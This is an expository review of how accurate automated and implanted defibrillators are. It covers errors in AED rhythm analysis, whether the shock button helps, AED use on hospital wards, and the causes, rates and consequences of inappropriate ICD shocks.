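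In practice, few people seem to use AEDs so indiscriminately. In Girona, 210 of the 231 activations involved someone who had collapsed and didn't respond. Of the other 21, 14 involved people who recovered quickly or never lost consciousness, and 7 were cases of antisocial behavior. If none of those 21 had a shockable rhythm, adding them to the analyzed cases lowers the shockable share only from 25% to about 22%. The AEDs kept no heart tracing for any of the 21, so nobody knows what the devices would have advised. Police, firefighters and ambulance crews had most of the Girona devices in use, and untrained passersby might be less careful about when to use one.

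An AED's accuracy therefore depends partly on the instructions to use it only on someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. These instructions keep p high, and a bystander can check both conditions without medical knowledge.

### Accuracy in real rescues

Rescuers may move the patient, press on the chest during the analysis or attach the pads badly, so researchers who review AED recordings try to separate the software's errors from the operator's.

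*Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (Macdonald et al., 2001) reviewed 3,448 rhythms from Boston between 1995 and 1997. Only two errors led to a needless shock, but 130 left a shockable rhythm untreated, about 19% of all shockable rhythms. The reviewers attributed 70 of these 130 errors to the operator and 55 to the device.

AEDs performed better in Dutch recordings from 2012 to 2014. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) reports that they recognized 99% of coarse VF and correctly advised against shocking 98% of other rhythms. Of 1,091 shock advices, 44 were wrong, 28 because of operators and 15 because of devices. Only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm. AEDs wrongly advised against a shock in 26 cases, 20 of them because of the software.

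*Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators* (2015) is less reassuring. Two physicians reviewed 837 AED analyses from 135 patients whom emergency medical crews had treated. The AEDs missed 23 of 148 shockable rhythms and classified 25 of 689 non-shockable rhythms as shockable. One in six advised shocks was therefore wrong, close to the table's figure for a specificity of 95%. The software alone caused 13 of these 25 errors. The results may differ from the Dutch ones because of the AED models, or because a few patients with unusual rhythms each contributed several analyses.

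The crews gave 15 needless shocks, and no patient's rhythm got worse afterward. The missed or late shocks mattered more. The reviewers judged six clinically relevant, and of those six patients, one died without regaining consciousness and four survived with some neurological damage.

The Girona study shows a similar imbalance, with no needless shocks but 8 of 47 shockable rhythms missed. Four of the eight cases of fine VF went unrecognized, a sensitivity of 50%, although the paper reports 33%. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children, the software missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and misread 3 of 1,515 nonshockable ones. It recognized 71 of 73 cases of coarser VF but only two of six cases of rapid VT. Six cases are too few to show much about how well AEDs detect VT in children.

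Newer software is designed to analyze the rhythm while compressions continue. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* covers 3,144 decisions in 285 patients, and most of the decisions were made with such software. Sensitivity was 94.9%, and specificity was at least 99.3% for every type of nonshockable rhythm. But all the patients had started with a shockable rhythm, so the results are weak evidence about people who were never in VF.

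Some operator errors happen before any analysis. FDA's Powerheart summary covers 19 reports of deaths between January 2014 and August 2016. The manufacturer investigated the devices itself and reported that in 11 cases the user had not properly peeled the pads from their plastic liner, so the AED kept prompting the user to open the pads and could not begin its analysis.

### What the button adds

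A lay user can't judge whether a semi-automatic AED has read the heart rhythm correctly, so having the user press the shock button doesn't guard against a wrong diagnosis. At most, it lets the user make sure no one is touching the patient, or withhold the shock if the patient moves or starts to breathe.

Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*, tested whether having to press a button to deliver the shock helps keep people clear of the patient. They randomly assigned 176 untrained people to a semi-automatic AED, which has the button, or a fully automatic one, which delivers the shock itself. Each person used it in a simulated arrest in which a bystander was holding the manikin's arm. In the 150 attempts they could analyze, both the rescuer and the bystander were clear at the moment of the shock in 34% of the fully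 automatic cases and 18% of the semi-automatic ones. Neither type did well, and the button clearly didn't make people safer. The researchers suggest that the fully automatic model's extra spoken instructions may explain the difference.

Touching the patient during a shock seems less dangerous than the warnings imply. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* found 29 accidents reported in the medical literature, including some from misuse and maintenance. Tingling and minor burns were common, and no rescuer or bystander had a life-threatening injury from a shock given to a patient. Many minor shocks must go unreported, but a death would probably be reported.

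Requiring the operator to press a button also means that some advised shocks aren't delivered. In the Dutch recordings, no shock followed 59 of the 1,091 shock advices, and in 33 of those cases the operator failed to deliver it. Fully automatic AEDs might prevent most of these missed shocks, but failure to press the button explains only about a quarter of the study's 129 errors, which also include wrong advice. Zijlstra and colleagues nonetheless conclude that fully automatic AEDs might prevent most errors. In five of the Powerheart death reports, the user had pressed the button before it began to flash, and the device delivered no shock.

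*In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators*, an older study of two neighboring emergency services, found that technicians gave the first shock 16.6 seconds after placing the leads with fully automatic models, against 44.3 seconds with semi-automatic ones. Survival was 26% with the fully automatic models and 0% with the semi-automatic ones. The time saved can't explain that gap, since by the King County formula a shock 28 seconds earlier raises survival by about half a percentage point. The two communities must have differed in other ways, or the groups were small enough for chance to play a large part.

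Removing the shock button does not help a user who struggles with an earlier step. Defibtech had 82 untrained people use its AEDs on manikins, and the share who delivered a shock ranged from 86.7% to 96.8% across groups. The lowest figure must be 13 of 15 people, and the only group of 15 was testing a fully automatic model.

The evidence suggests that the shock button adds little when a layperson uses the defibrillator, and that it occasionally prevents a shock from being given. It may be more useful to an ambulance crew. In *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators*, the AEDs wrongly classified 25 rhythms as shockable, but the patients received only 15 needless shocks. A trained person may have decided to withhold some of the other ten.

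### How regulators came to allow lay use

AEDs were tools for trained hospital and emergency staff before laws widened access, according to *Matters of the Heart*, a device-industry trade article in MD+DI. But in March 1999, Minnesota's Health Technology Advisory Committee noted the trend toward placing AEDs widely and, in *Automatic External Defibrillators (AED)*, asked for a study of their usefulness, placement and cost-effectiveness first.

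FDA first allowed an AED to be sold without a prescription in September 2004, when it cleared the Philips HeartStart Home (on September 16, according to Innolitics). The large randomized trial of public AEDs had been published a month earlier, and all its volunteers had been trained. A September commentary on the trial, *Public-Access Defibrillation* (2004), called AEDs safe and effective in the hands of trained volunteers, particularly in public places. The HeartStart Home was for people at home who might have no training. FDA allowed its sale on evidence that the device worked and that people could operate it, before anyone knew whether owning one would save lives. The trial of home AEDs, published in 2008, found no reduction in deaths.

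Other models kept the prescription requirement. ZOLL's *Fully Automatic AED Plus Administrator's Guide* states that federal law restricts the device's sale to licensed practitioners or their orders. Such an order comes long before any emergency and does not affect whether a particular patient gets a shock.

AEDs reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, even though they were in class III. In January 2011 most members of an FDA advisory panel favored premarket approval instead, because it would allow better oversight of manufacturing and of devices already in use. This concern about hardware led to the 2015 order requiring premarket approval. The approvals that followed relied heavily on evidence the manufacturers already had. For the Powerheart, this included a study of 117 monitored patients in which the software flagged all 92 dangerous rhythms and raised 6 false alarms.

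For lay use, manufacturers also had to show that people could follow the prompts. Nearly all the participants in the Powerheart tests delivered a shock, with median times of 63 to 100 seconds. According to FDA's summary, these tests included at least 15 people from each user group and were meant to reveal common mistakes, not to produce statistically significant results. Independent results can be much worse. Dong, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator* that most untrained laypeople cannot operate an AED effectively. In their test after three months, 55% of participants aged 18 to 24 delivered a shock successfully, but only 26% of those aged 55 to 65 did.

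FDA treated full automation as a minor change. In October 2012 it cleared a fully automatic version of ZOLL's AED Plus, according to Innolitics (2012). ZOLL described the change as a software change and called the device "substantially equivalent" to its predecessor. The summary on Innolitics' site gives no sample size for tests of the new feature. Defibtech's fully automatic model followed in January 2013. After FDA began requiring approval instead of clearance, its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2017) covered both versions of the AED Plus in a single decision and set the same training requirement for both. In October 2022 FDA approved an AED from Avive Solutions, which FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes as fully automatic.

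## Automated defibrillators in hospitals, where clinicians are nearby

An AED can save less time on a hospital ward, where nurses are down the corridor and a resuscitation team usually arrives within a few minutes, than outside a hospital, where an ambulance may be ten minutes away. If it is still faster than the staff, it should save some lives, but the largest study of the question found no survival gain among patients with shockable rhythms, and lower survival among all other patients, when staff used an AED.

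### How AEDs reached the wards

A manual defibrillator displays the heart's rhythm and leaves the user to decide whether to shock. Many ward nurses aren't trained to read the display, so a shock may have to wait for someone who is. According to Stewart's critical history, *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital* (2017), leaders of the American Heart Association (AHA) took up this problem in the mid-1980s, expecting AEDs to let bedside nurses give the shock themselves. The AHA and its international partners endorsed hospital AEDs in 2000, although their task force had acknowledged that no direct evidence supported them. Most US hospitals adopted the technology over the next 15 years, often in devices with both manual and automated modes.

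The early studies were weak. Two hospitals reported good survival but had no comparison group. At a third, 10 of 64 patients with shockable rhythms survived after the hospital installed AEDs and trained its staff intensively, compared with 4 of 176 before. The researchers acknowledged that the training and extra attention might explain the improvement. Survival before the change was also unusually low, at about 2%, while a registry of US hospitals from the same period recorded 34%.

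Data from that registry provided a better argument for ward AEDs. In *Delayed time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2008), the cardiologist Paul Chan and his colleagues studied 6,789 patients at 369 hospitals whose arrest began in VF or in VT without a pulse. Guidelines called for a shock within two minutes. The median time was one minute, but about 30% of patients waited more than two. BioWorld reported that 22% of the patients with delayed shocks left the hospital alive, compared with 39% of the others. Delays were more common at night and on weekends, in units without heart monitoring and in hospitals with fewer than 250 beds, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Delayed Defibrillation Common in Hospitals* (2008). They were also more common among Black patients.

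A follow-up, *Hospital variation in time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chan, Nichol and colleagues, 2009), covered 200 hospitals. After adjustment, the share of late shocks ranged from 2.4% at the best hospital to 50.9% at the worst, according to NEJM Clinician. The usual hospital characteristics explained little of this variation, so it was unclear how the best hospitals avoided delays.

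### The 2010 registry study

The 2008 study included only patients with a rhythm that a shock can treat. Ward staff don't know the rhythm when they reach for an AED, so a fair test has to include patients with any rhythm. *Automated external defibrillators and survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2010) does this, covering 11,695 patients who had an arrest between January 2000 and August 2008 at 204 US hospitals that had put AEDs on general wards. Staff used an AED on 4,515 of them (38.6%).

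| First rhythm | Share of patients | Survived, AED used | Survived, no AED | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shockable | 17.8% | 38.4% | 39.8% | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| Not shockable | 82.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) |
| All | 100% | 16.3% | 19.3% | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) |

The non-shockable rhythms were flat line and pulseless electrical activity, in which the heart's electrical signal looks organized but the muscle pumps no blood. The ratios are adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals. A ratio of 0.74 means that patients with these rhythms were 26% less likely to survive if staff used an AED.

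If the AED caused that difference, about four fewer patients survived for every 100 with a non-shockable rhythm. These patients outnumber those with shockable rhythms by more than four to one, so an AED would have to add about 18 survivors per 100 shockable arrests to offset that loss. The 2008 figures suggest that the gain would be much smaller. Even if AEDs had made every late shock prompt, and this had raised those patients' survival from 22% to 39%, survival across all shockable arrests would have risen by only about five percentage points.

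Chan and colleagues contrast the one in five hospital arrests that have a shockable rhythm with the 45% to 71% found in public places. That helps explain why AEDs worked so well in casinos, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the shockable share across all treated arrests outside US hospitals is about the same as inside them. The settings also differ in what happens without an AED, since a collapsed shopper gets no shock until a crew arrives, while a ward patient has professional help within minutes.

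### What the AED costs in compressions

A patient with a flat line needs uninterrupted chest compressions, adrenaline, and treatment for the cause of the arrest. An AED interrupts compressions to analyze the heart rhythm once the pads are on, and again every two minutes. The pause may lead to a life-saving shock for a patient in VF, but it has no benefit for a patient with a flat line.

Recordings from a German hospital give a rough estimate of the time lost. Wurmb, Vollmer and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of in-hospital cardiac arrest events with the focus on Automated External Defibrillators*, analyzed 46 arrests at the university hospital in Würzburg, where nurses used ward AEDs until a central team arrived. The median time from switching on the AED to the first compression was 34 seconds. Most users apparently waited through all the spoken prompts, which begin with advice to stay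 calm. Each rhythm analysis took about 10 seconds.

In a hypothetical comparison, a rescuer using an automated defibrillator starts compressions at 34 seconds and stops for 10 seconds after every two minutes of CPR. A skilled rescuer using a manual defibrillator starts compressions at once and needs a five-second pause to read it.

| Time until the team takes over | Without compressions, AED | Without compressions, skilled manual user |
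|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 44 seconds (18%) | 5 seconds (2%) |
| 10 minutes | 74 seconds (12%) | 20 seconds (3%) |

Using the AED adds 54 seconds of delay over ten minutes, 34 of them before the first compression. The slow start therefore accounts for more of the delay than the analysis does, and training can shorten it. An AED begins its analysis as soon as the pads are on the chest, so nurses who know this can skip the prompts. Wurmb and colleagues cite a simulation with eight AED models in which the first compression came after 50 seconds when rescuers followed every prompt and significantly sooner when they didn't.

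The actual pauses in Würzburg were much longer than the estimate. Patients went without compressions for 41% of the time, and the AED's prompts and analyses can account for less than a third of that. Rescue breaths and the handover to the team probably took up much of the rest. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much compression time the nurses would have lost without an AED.

Soar, Böttiger and colleagues warn in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Advanced Life Support* (2025) that a delay of even 5 to 10 seconds between the last compression and the shock lowers the chance that the shock will work. A study of five Danish hospitals, led by Moritz Nettinger, found that the pause around each shock was 7.9 seconds shorter with manual defibrillators than with AEDs, and the pause for each analysis was 3.2 seconds shorter, according to Medical Dialogues' *Electrifying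 Insights* (2025).

### Whether the AED caused the deaths

A one-minute delay in compressions seems too short to explain four fewer survivors per 100 patients. Under the King County formula, delaying CPR by a minute lowers survival by 2.3 percentage points, and that figure comes from people in VF, who have the best chance of recovery. Either AEDs disrupt care in other ways, or the patients who got one differed from those who didn't.

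Using an AED may disrupt treatment with adrenaline. Danish researchers have suggested that staff who see a non-shockable rhythm on a manual defibrillator give the drug early, which improves survival, while staff who rely on an AED usually have only basic training and can't give it.

Differences between patients look like a weak explanation for the 2010 results. A 2013 AHA statement argued that hospitals had probably placed AEDs in areas that the resuscitation team served less well, but Stewart objects that the results were the same in monitored and unmonitored units. They also held when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital unit.

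The comparison could still be biased after that matching. If a patient's pulse returns after one minute of compressions, before anyone has fetched a device, the registry would record a survivor without an AED, which makes the comparison group look better. This can easily happen with a non-shockable rhythm, since the patient doesn't need a defibrillator to recover. It should happen much less with VF, where almost everyone who survives has had a shock from some device. The comparison among shockable arrests is therefore probably fairer, and it showed no difference. The evidence that AEDs don't help on wards is stronger than the evidence that they cause deaths.

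A randomized trial could settle this, but Stewart considers one practically impossible. Assigning nurses without manual training to a manual defibrillator would delay the shock, and randomizing whole hospitals would require hospitals without AEDs, but few remain. Hospital trials on cardiac arrest are also rare in general; *Management and prevention of in-hospital cardiac arrest* cites reviews of more than 150 randomized trials on cardiac arrest, fewer than 10% of which took place only in hospitals.

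### Results from other countries

Stewart says two single-hospital studies, one from an Australian teaching hospital, agree with the 2010 result. Wurmb and colleagues describe the Australian study differently, reporting that the pulse returned in 54% of 84 patients who had an AED and in 35% of those who didn't. Both descriptions could be right, because many patients whose pulse returns die before they leave the hospital. Wurmb and colleagues also cite a prospective study that found similar rates of return with and without an AED. The rate for all patients in that study rose from 48% in 2008 to 72% in 2012, possibly because nurses and doctors were better trained.

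In Würzburg, three of the 46 patients were in VF and regained a pulse after an AED shock, before the hospital's team arrived. The team could take 8 to 10 minutes to cross the campus, so these are the cases in which an AED most plausibly saved a life.

In *Distribution and use of automated external defibrillators*, Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues (2022) found AEDs in 93% of Denmark's 46 hospitals with a resuscitation team. Each AED was used less than once a year on average. Staff used an AED in 13% of 3,204 cardiac arrests in 2016 and 2017. An AED detected a shockable first rhythm before the team arrived, and then delivered a shock, in only 25 arrests. The teams' median response time was three minutes, which leaves an AED little time to make a difference.

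Patients were 28% more likely to regain a pulse if someone checked the rhythm before the team came. The increase was 9% for checks with an AED and 19% for checks with a manual defibrillator, but the uncertainty is too wide to say that the devices differ. Among shockable rhythms alone, an early AED check raised the chance by 59%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a near tripling, which is compatible with a real benefit for a small group. The database did not include survival to discharge or CPR quality, and people who check a rhythm promptly may also be better at compressions.

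Shockable rhythms may be rarest in the places that rely most on AEDs. In *Cardiac arrests in unmonitored wards*, a three-year study of one hospital, 8.3% of 96 ward patients had a shockable rhythm, and the most common cause of arrest was respiratory. Staff had attached a defibrillator of any kind to six patients before the resuscitation team arrived, which took a median of four minutes.

### What the 2025 guidelines ask of clinicians

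Clinicians may be faster than AEDs, but they seem to be no better at reading the rhythm. In the 2025 Danish study, AEDs recognized all the shockable rhythms, while clinicians with manual defibrillators recognized 78.4%. Specificity was about 96% for both. *Manual vs. Automated Defibrillators*, from the Research Center for Emergency Medicine, reports that the same study found no difference in accuracy, so the gap may be less certain than the percentages suggest. Its summary supports using AEDs in the first phase of a hospital arrest.

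Soar and colleagues also warn that manual use may lead to more unnecessary shocks and more missed shocks than following an AED's prompts. Their European guidelines therefore recommend manual defibrillators only for rescuers who can identify the rhythm within five seconds and give any shock with less than five seconds' interruption. Anyone else should switch the device to AED mode. The 2021 edition was unclear on this point.

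The guidelines still recommend that all hospital staff be able to give a shock, with an AED or manually, and that hospitals deliver it in under three minutes. If an AED is already running when the advanced team arrives, the team should follow its prompts and change to a manual device during a two-minute block of compressions, so that the change adds no extra pause. In Würzburg, the team changed devices in 29 of 46 cases and in six of them also replaced the pads, although the old ones fitted the new device.

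Where hospitals should place AEDs is less settled. After the 2010 study, the Australian cardiologist Peter Thompson told MJA InSight+ (*Hospital heart attack findings a shock*, 2010) that critical care areas with well-trained staff don't need AEDs, but that remote wards and outpatient areas might. This fits the argument that AEDs help by shortening the time to a shock, though the registry showed no benefit in unmonitored units either.

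### Shortening the pauses

An AED's slow start would disappear if the pads were on the chest before the arrest. *In hospital cardiac arrest* describes a bedside defibrillator, FDA-approved for hospitals, that staff can program to shock a dangerous ventricular rhythm automatically. It can deliver the shock without anyone's involvement, but only to patients whom staff have already connected. In Würzburg, a monitor detected only 6 of the 46 arrests.

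Software that reads the rhythm during compressions would reduce the later pauses and could remove about 40 of the 74 seconds lost in the ten-minute example. Soar and colleagues accept that clinicians don't need to stop for a rhythm check if a defibrillator filters out the distortion from compressions and displays a flat line. The four in five patients whose rhythm no shock can treat have the most to gain, but the software's accuracy is least certain for them.

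## Shocks from implanted defibrillators that were not needed

An ICD delivers shocks without a bystander to confirm that the patient has collapsed, and it monitors the heart for years, so rare errors add up. *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure* (Poole, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) examined the 811 people who received an ICD in the SCD-HeFT trial. Over a median of 45.5 months, 22.4% had at least one shock for VT or VF, and 17.4% had at least one inappropriate shock.

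### Counting beats

For an ICD, which times the interval between beats, 300 milliseconds means a rate of 200 beats a minute. The cardiologist sets one or more rate zones, each with its own treatment. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, describe the logic of their employer's devices. In the standard two-zone setup, the VT zone starts at 160 beats a minute and the VF zone at 200. In each zone, detection runs as follows:

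1. The device keeps the ten most recent intervals and labels each one fast or slow.
2. When eight of the ten are fast, it declares an episode and starts a timer.
3. If the count of fast intervals drops below six, the timer goes back to zero.
4. When the timer runs out and the latest interval is still in the zone, the device treats the rhythm, unless further tests tell it to hold back.

At 180 beats a minute, eight intervals take about 2.7 seconds, so with a 2.5-second timer the device decides roughly five seconds after the fast rhythm starts. Charging for a shock then takes another 5 to 10 seconds, according to Poole and colleagues. The device requires only eight of ten intervals because some VF waves are too small for it to count. The SCD-HeFT devices, made by Medtronic, instead waited for 18 of 24 beats at 188 a minute or faster, and could then give up to six shocks in one episode.

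### Separating VT from other fast rhythms

A healthy heart can also exceed 160 beats a minute during exercise, as can a heart in atrial fibrillation (AF), in which the upper chambers quiver and pass on beats at irregular intervals. Rate alone doesn't distinguish these rhythms from VT, so ICDs apply other tests, usually only in the VT zone.

| Test | What points to VT | Where the test goes wrong |
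|---|---|---|
| Onset | The rate jumps suddenly, whereas exercise raises it gradually | VT that starts during exercise; upper-chamber rhythms that start suddenly |
| Stability | Intervals are regular, whereas AF makes them vary | Very fast AF, which looks regular; the irregular forms of VT |
| Waveform | Beats differ in shape from a stored sample of the patient's normal beat | Without a stored sample, every fast rhythm counts as different |
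| Chamber comparison | The ventricles beat faster than the upper chambers | Rhythms in which both beat at the same rate |

ICDs treat a fast heart rate by default. In Boston Scientific's devices, the tests can only withhold a treatment that the rate has already triggered, and an optional further timer overrides them if the fast rate goes on too long. In the VF zone, ICDs typically treat without any of these tests, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019). A patient whose AF drives the ventricles above 200 beats a minute may therefore get a shock, however irregular the rhythm is.

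This reverses the priorities of the AED goals, which are stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones. That makes sense for people whom doctors have already judged to be at high risk and who may be alone when VF starts. Levine (2002), in *Arrhythmia Diagnosis Following an ICD Shock*, wrote that he and many other physicians at first let the tests run without acting on the results, because they preferred giving unnecessary treatment to withholding treatment a patient needed. ICDs do sometimes withhold needed treatment. *Short-long-short mechanism triggering sustained ventricular tachycardia* describes a patient in true VT whose ICD calculated a change of rate below its 9% threshold, classified the onset as gradual and gave no treatment.

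Comparing the chambers generally requires a second lead, a wire that senses the upper chambers. In early studies this raised specificity to as much as 80% to 90% with no loss of sensitivity, according to *Selecting Dual Chamber or Single Chamber Implantable Defibrillators*. But Fleeman and Aleong cite pooled analyses in which two-lead devices gave no fewer inappropriate shocks. Even at 90% specificity, one in ten fast upper-chamber episodes would be misclassified as ventricular, and some patients have many such episodes. The extra information can also cause errors. In *Inappropriate Detection of a Supraventricular Tachycardia as Dual Tachycardia*, a 60-year-old man's two-lead ICD first classified a fast upper-chamber rhythm correctly, then reclassified it as that rhythm plus VT and shocked him repeatedly.

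### Inappropriate and unnecessary shocks

Unlike an inappropriate shock, an unnecessary one treats a true ventricular tachycardia, but one that would have stopped by itself. Doctors can identify inappropriate shocks from the device's stored recordings, but they can't identify unnecessary ones, because the shock ends the rhythm before anyone can see whether it would have stopped. Trials of longer waiting times give an indirect estimate of how many treatments are unnecessary. In the RELEVANT trial of people with heart failure not due to coronary disease, waiting about five seconds longer eliminated 91% of treatments, according to *The Defibrillation Conundrum*.

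Researchers also define inappropriate shocks differently. Poole and colleagues counted a shock as inappropriate if it came after a short run of ventricular tachycardia had already ended. Under the definition in *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, a shock is appropriate if a ventricular rhythm met the programmed criteria, so the same shock could count as appropriate.

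### Causes

In transvenous ICDs, whose leads run through a vein into the heart, fast upper-chamber rhythms cause most inappropriate shocks. Fleeman and Aleong report that AF was the leading cause in both SCD-HeFT and MADIT-II, followed by other upper-chamber rhythms, including the normal response to exertion, and then by misread signals. An earlier study cited in *Relationship between device‐detected subclinical atrial fibrillation and heart failure* found inappropriate treatment in 13% of patients without AF and 32% of those with permanent AF. In children, the heart's normal rhythm can also be fast enough to trigger a shock. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy in paediatric patients for primary vs. secondary prevention* reports 13 inappropriate shocks in nine children. All eight shocks with a known cause came from fast upper-chamber rhythms, and in five of them the rhythm was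 the heart's normal one.

An ICD can also misread electrical signals, so it may detect a fast heart rate when the heart isn't beating fast. Each heartbeat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers fire, a tall R wave as the ventricles fire, and a T wave as the ventricles recover. If the ICD counts the T wave or P wave of each heartbeat as another beat, it registers a heart rate of 100 beats a minute as 200. Muscle activity, nearby electrical equipment and damaged leads can also produce signals that resemble beats.

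How often ICDs give unneeded shocks depends on where the electrodes are. A subcutaneous ICD has its lead under the skin of the chest, outside the ribs, and an extravascular ICD has it just beneath the breastbone. Both designs keep the lead out of the veins and the heart, but the heart's signal is harder to read from these positions. The table combines Fleeman and Aleong's summary of a transvenous study, figures for the subcutaneous registry EFFORTLESS from *Evolution of extravascular implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy for ventricular arrhythmias*, and two Medtronic studies of its extravascular device. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* (Friedman, Murgatroyd and colleagues, 2024) reports the pivotal trial, and *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through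 1 Year* (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports the Enlighten registry.

| ICD type and study | Fast upper-chamber rhythms | P or T waves counted as beats | Muscle, equipment or lead noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transvenous, ALTITUDE-NOISE (1,570 shocks) | Up to 91.5% | Under 1% | About 8% |
| Subcutaneous, EFFORTLESS | 18.7% | 68.3% | 16.8% |
| Extravascular, pivotal trial (135 episodes) | 10% | 51% | 26% |
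| Extravascular, Enlighten (74 episodes) | 26% | 32% | 41% |

The EFFORTLESS percentages add up to slightly more than 100%, and the pivotal trial's percentages leave out some less common causes. The extravascular lead lies close to the heart's right upper chamber, which is why it has trouble with P waves.

Medtronic added software called Smart Sense to filter out P waves. In Enlighten, 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock in the first year, compared with 9.8% in the pivotal trial. But the rate of shocks due to P waves fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, less than a quarter of the overall improvement. Boersma and colleagues suggest that better implant technique, programming and patient selection also helped.

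### How often they happen

| ICD type | Study | Patients with an inappropriate shock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transvenous | MADIT-II | 13.9% over 21 months | Poole and colleagues |
| Transvenous | SCD-HeFT | 17.4% over 45.5 months | Poole and colleagues |
| Mostly transvenous | 16 trials published 2002 to 2015 | 6.4% a year | Fleeman and Aleong |
| Transvenous | PainFree SST | 1.9% a year | Fleeman and Aleong |
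| Subcutaneous | First US trial | 13.1% at 1 year | Friedman and colleagues |
| Subcutaneous | UNTOUCHED | 3.1% at 1 year | Friedman and colleagues |
| Subcutaneous | MODULAR ATP | 8.5% at 1 year | Boersma and colleagues |
| Extravascular | Pivotal trial | 9.8% at 1 year, 17.5% at 3 years | Friedman and colleagues |
| Extravascular | Enlighten | 7.1% at 1 year | Boersma and colleagues |

The SCD-HeFT figure for unneeded shocks is higher than the MADIT-II figure only because the follow-up was longer. Dividing each figure by the length of follow-up gives about 4.6% a year for SCD-HeFT and 8% for MADIT-II. SCD-HeFT's high threshold of 188 beats a minute probably kept many upper-chamber rhythms from triggering a shock.

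Rates of unneeded shocks from transvenous devices have fallen since then, and Boersma and colleagues put the recent first-year rate for single-lead models at about 2.5% to 5%. Rates for subcutaneous devices vary partly because the trials enrolled different patients. UNTOUCHED enrolled only people who had never had a dangerous arrhythmia, while MODULAR ATP also included people who had.

The PRAETORIAN trial randomly assigned 849 people to a subcutaneous or transvenous ICD between 2011 and 2017. After a median of 49 months, 9.7% of the subcutaneous group and 7.3% of the transvenous group had received an inappropriate shock, according to *Subcutaneous defibrillator (S-ICD)*. Complications were less common in the subcutaneous group (5.9% versus 9.8%). The investigators then followed consenting patients for up to four more years. *Device-Related Complications in Transvenous Versus Subcutaneous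 Defibrillator Therapy During Long-Term Follow-Up* (Olde Nordkamp, de Veld and colleagues, 2025) reports complications and deaths from this extension but does not report inappropriate shocks, so the randomized comparison of shocks ends at about four years.

### What a needless shock does to the patient

A person whose heart is pumping normally feels the full shock. *Inappropriate shock caused by P wave oversensing in an entirely subcutaneous ICD* (Mulder, Maass and Blaauw, 2018) describes a 28-year-old woman who had cycled home and was short of breath when she felt a bang and an intense burning behind the breastbone. Her ICD had shocked her because it counted her P waves as heartbeats.

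The shock comes without warning, and the patient can't know whether it was needed until a clinic reads the device's memory. Some people become anxious about the next shock and avoid whatever they were doing when they were shocked, and some develop symptoms of trauma. It is unclear how common these reactions are after inappropriate shocks in particular. Having an ICD doesn't seem to be distressing on average, since SCD-HeFT patients who got one had better psychological well-being than those on placebo, according to NEJM Clinician. But two-thirds of the ICD patients never had a shock, so the average may not reflect distress among those who did.

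One needless shock is often followed by another, because the shock doesn't remove its cause. A damaged lead keeps producing noise, and pain and fear can speed up a heart that was already beating too fast for the device's settings. In SCD-HeFT, 43% of the patients with an inappropriate shock had a further episode. Doctors can often prevent more of these shocks without surgery. In the extravascular pivotal trial, 30 of the 41 patients managed this way had no further inappropriate shocks.

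A shock delivered while the ventricles are recovering from a beat can start VF. *GDMT for heart failure and the clinician's conundrum*, an opinion article critical of ICDs, lists shocks that provoke arrhythmias among the harms but gives no rate. Deaths from such shocks appear to be rare. In SCD-HeFT, 2 of the 87 patients who had only inappropriate shocks died suddenly of an arrhythmia (2.3%), compared with 13 of the 542 who never had a shock (2.4%). This comparison would miss patients whose ICD started VF and then stopped it, because they would also have received an appropriate shock.

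Fleeman and Aleong cite a study of 10,266 patients in which care after an inappropriate shock cost about as much as care after an appropriate one. About half the patients had coronary angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries. In Enlighten, inappropriate shocks led to a hospital stay or further surgery for 12 patients. Because of such shocks, doctors removed the ICD from three patients and switched off all its treatments in another, who then had no protection from the ICD against VF.

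### Whether the shock shortens life

Poole and colleagues found that patients were about twice as likely to die after an inappropriate shock as similar patients without one (hazard ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 3.05). After an appropriate shock, the hazard ratio was 5.68. In the earlier MADIT-II trial, the risk of death also roughly doubled after inappropriate shocks.

The raw counts seem to contradict this, since 11.5% of the 87 patients who had only inappropriate shocks died, compared with 15.9% of those who never had a shock. But the first group was younger, with a median age of 54 against 61, and about half as likely to have heart failure from coronary disease. Its members also had to live long enough to receive a shock. The researchers' model adjusts for such differences and counts each patient as unshocked until the first shock. Its estimate also draws on the 54 patients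 who had both kinds of shock.

Some of these shocks came when the patient was already dying. When the researchers excluded shocks in the last 24 hours of life, the ratio for inappropriate shocks fell to 1.57 (confidence interval 0.99 to 2.50), so chance could explain the remaining association.

DAIC's *Study Finds Defibrillator Shocks May Increase Mortality, HRS Disputes Claim* (2008) reported that the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart rhythm specialists, disputed the idea that shocks raise mortality. Its president, Mark Estes, replied that the SCD-HeFT trial clearly showed that implanted defibrillators save lives. It did, but a device can save lives overall even if some of its shocks do harm.

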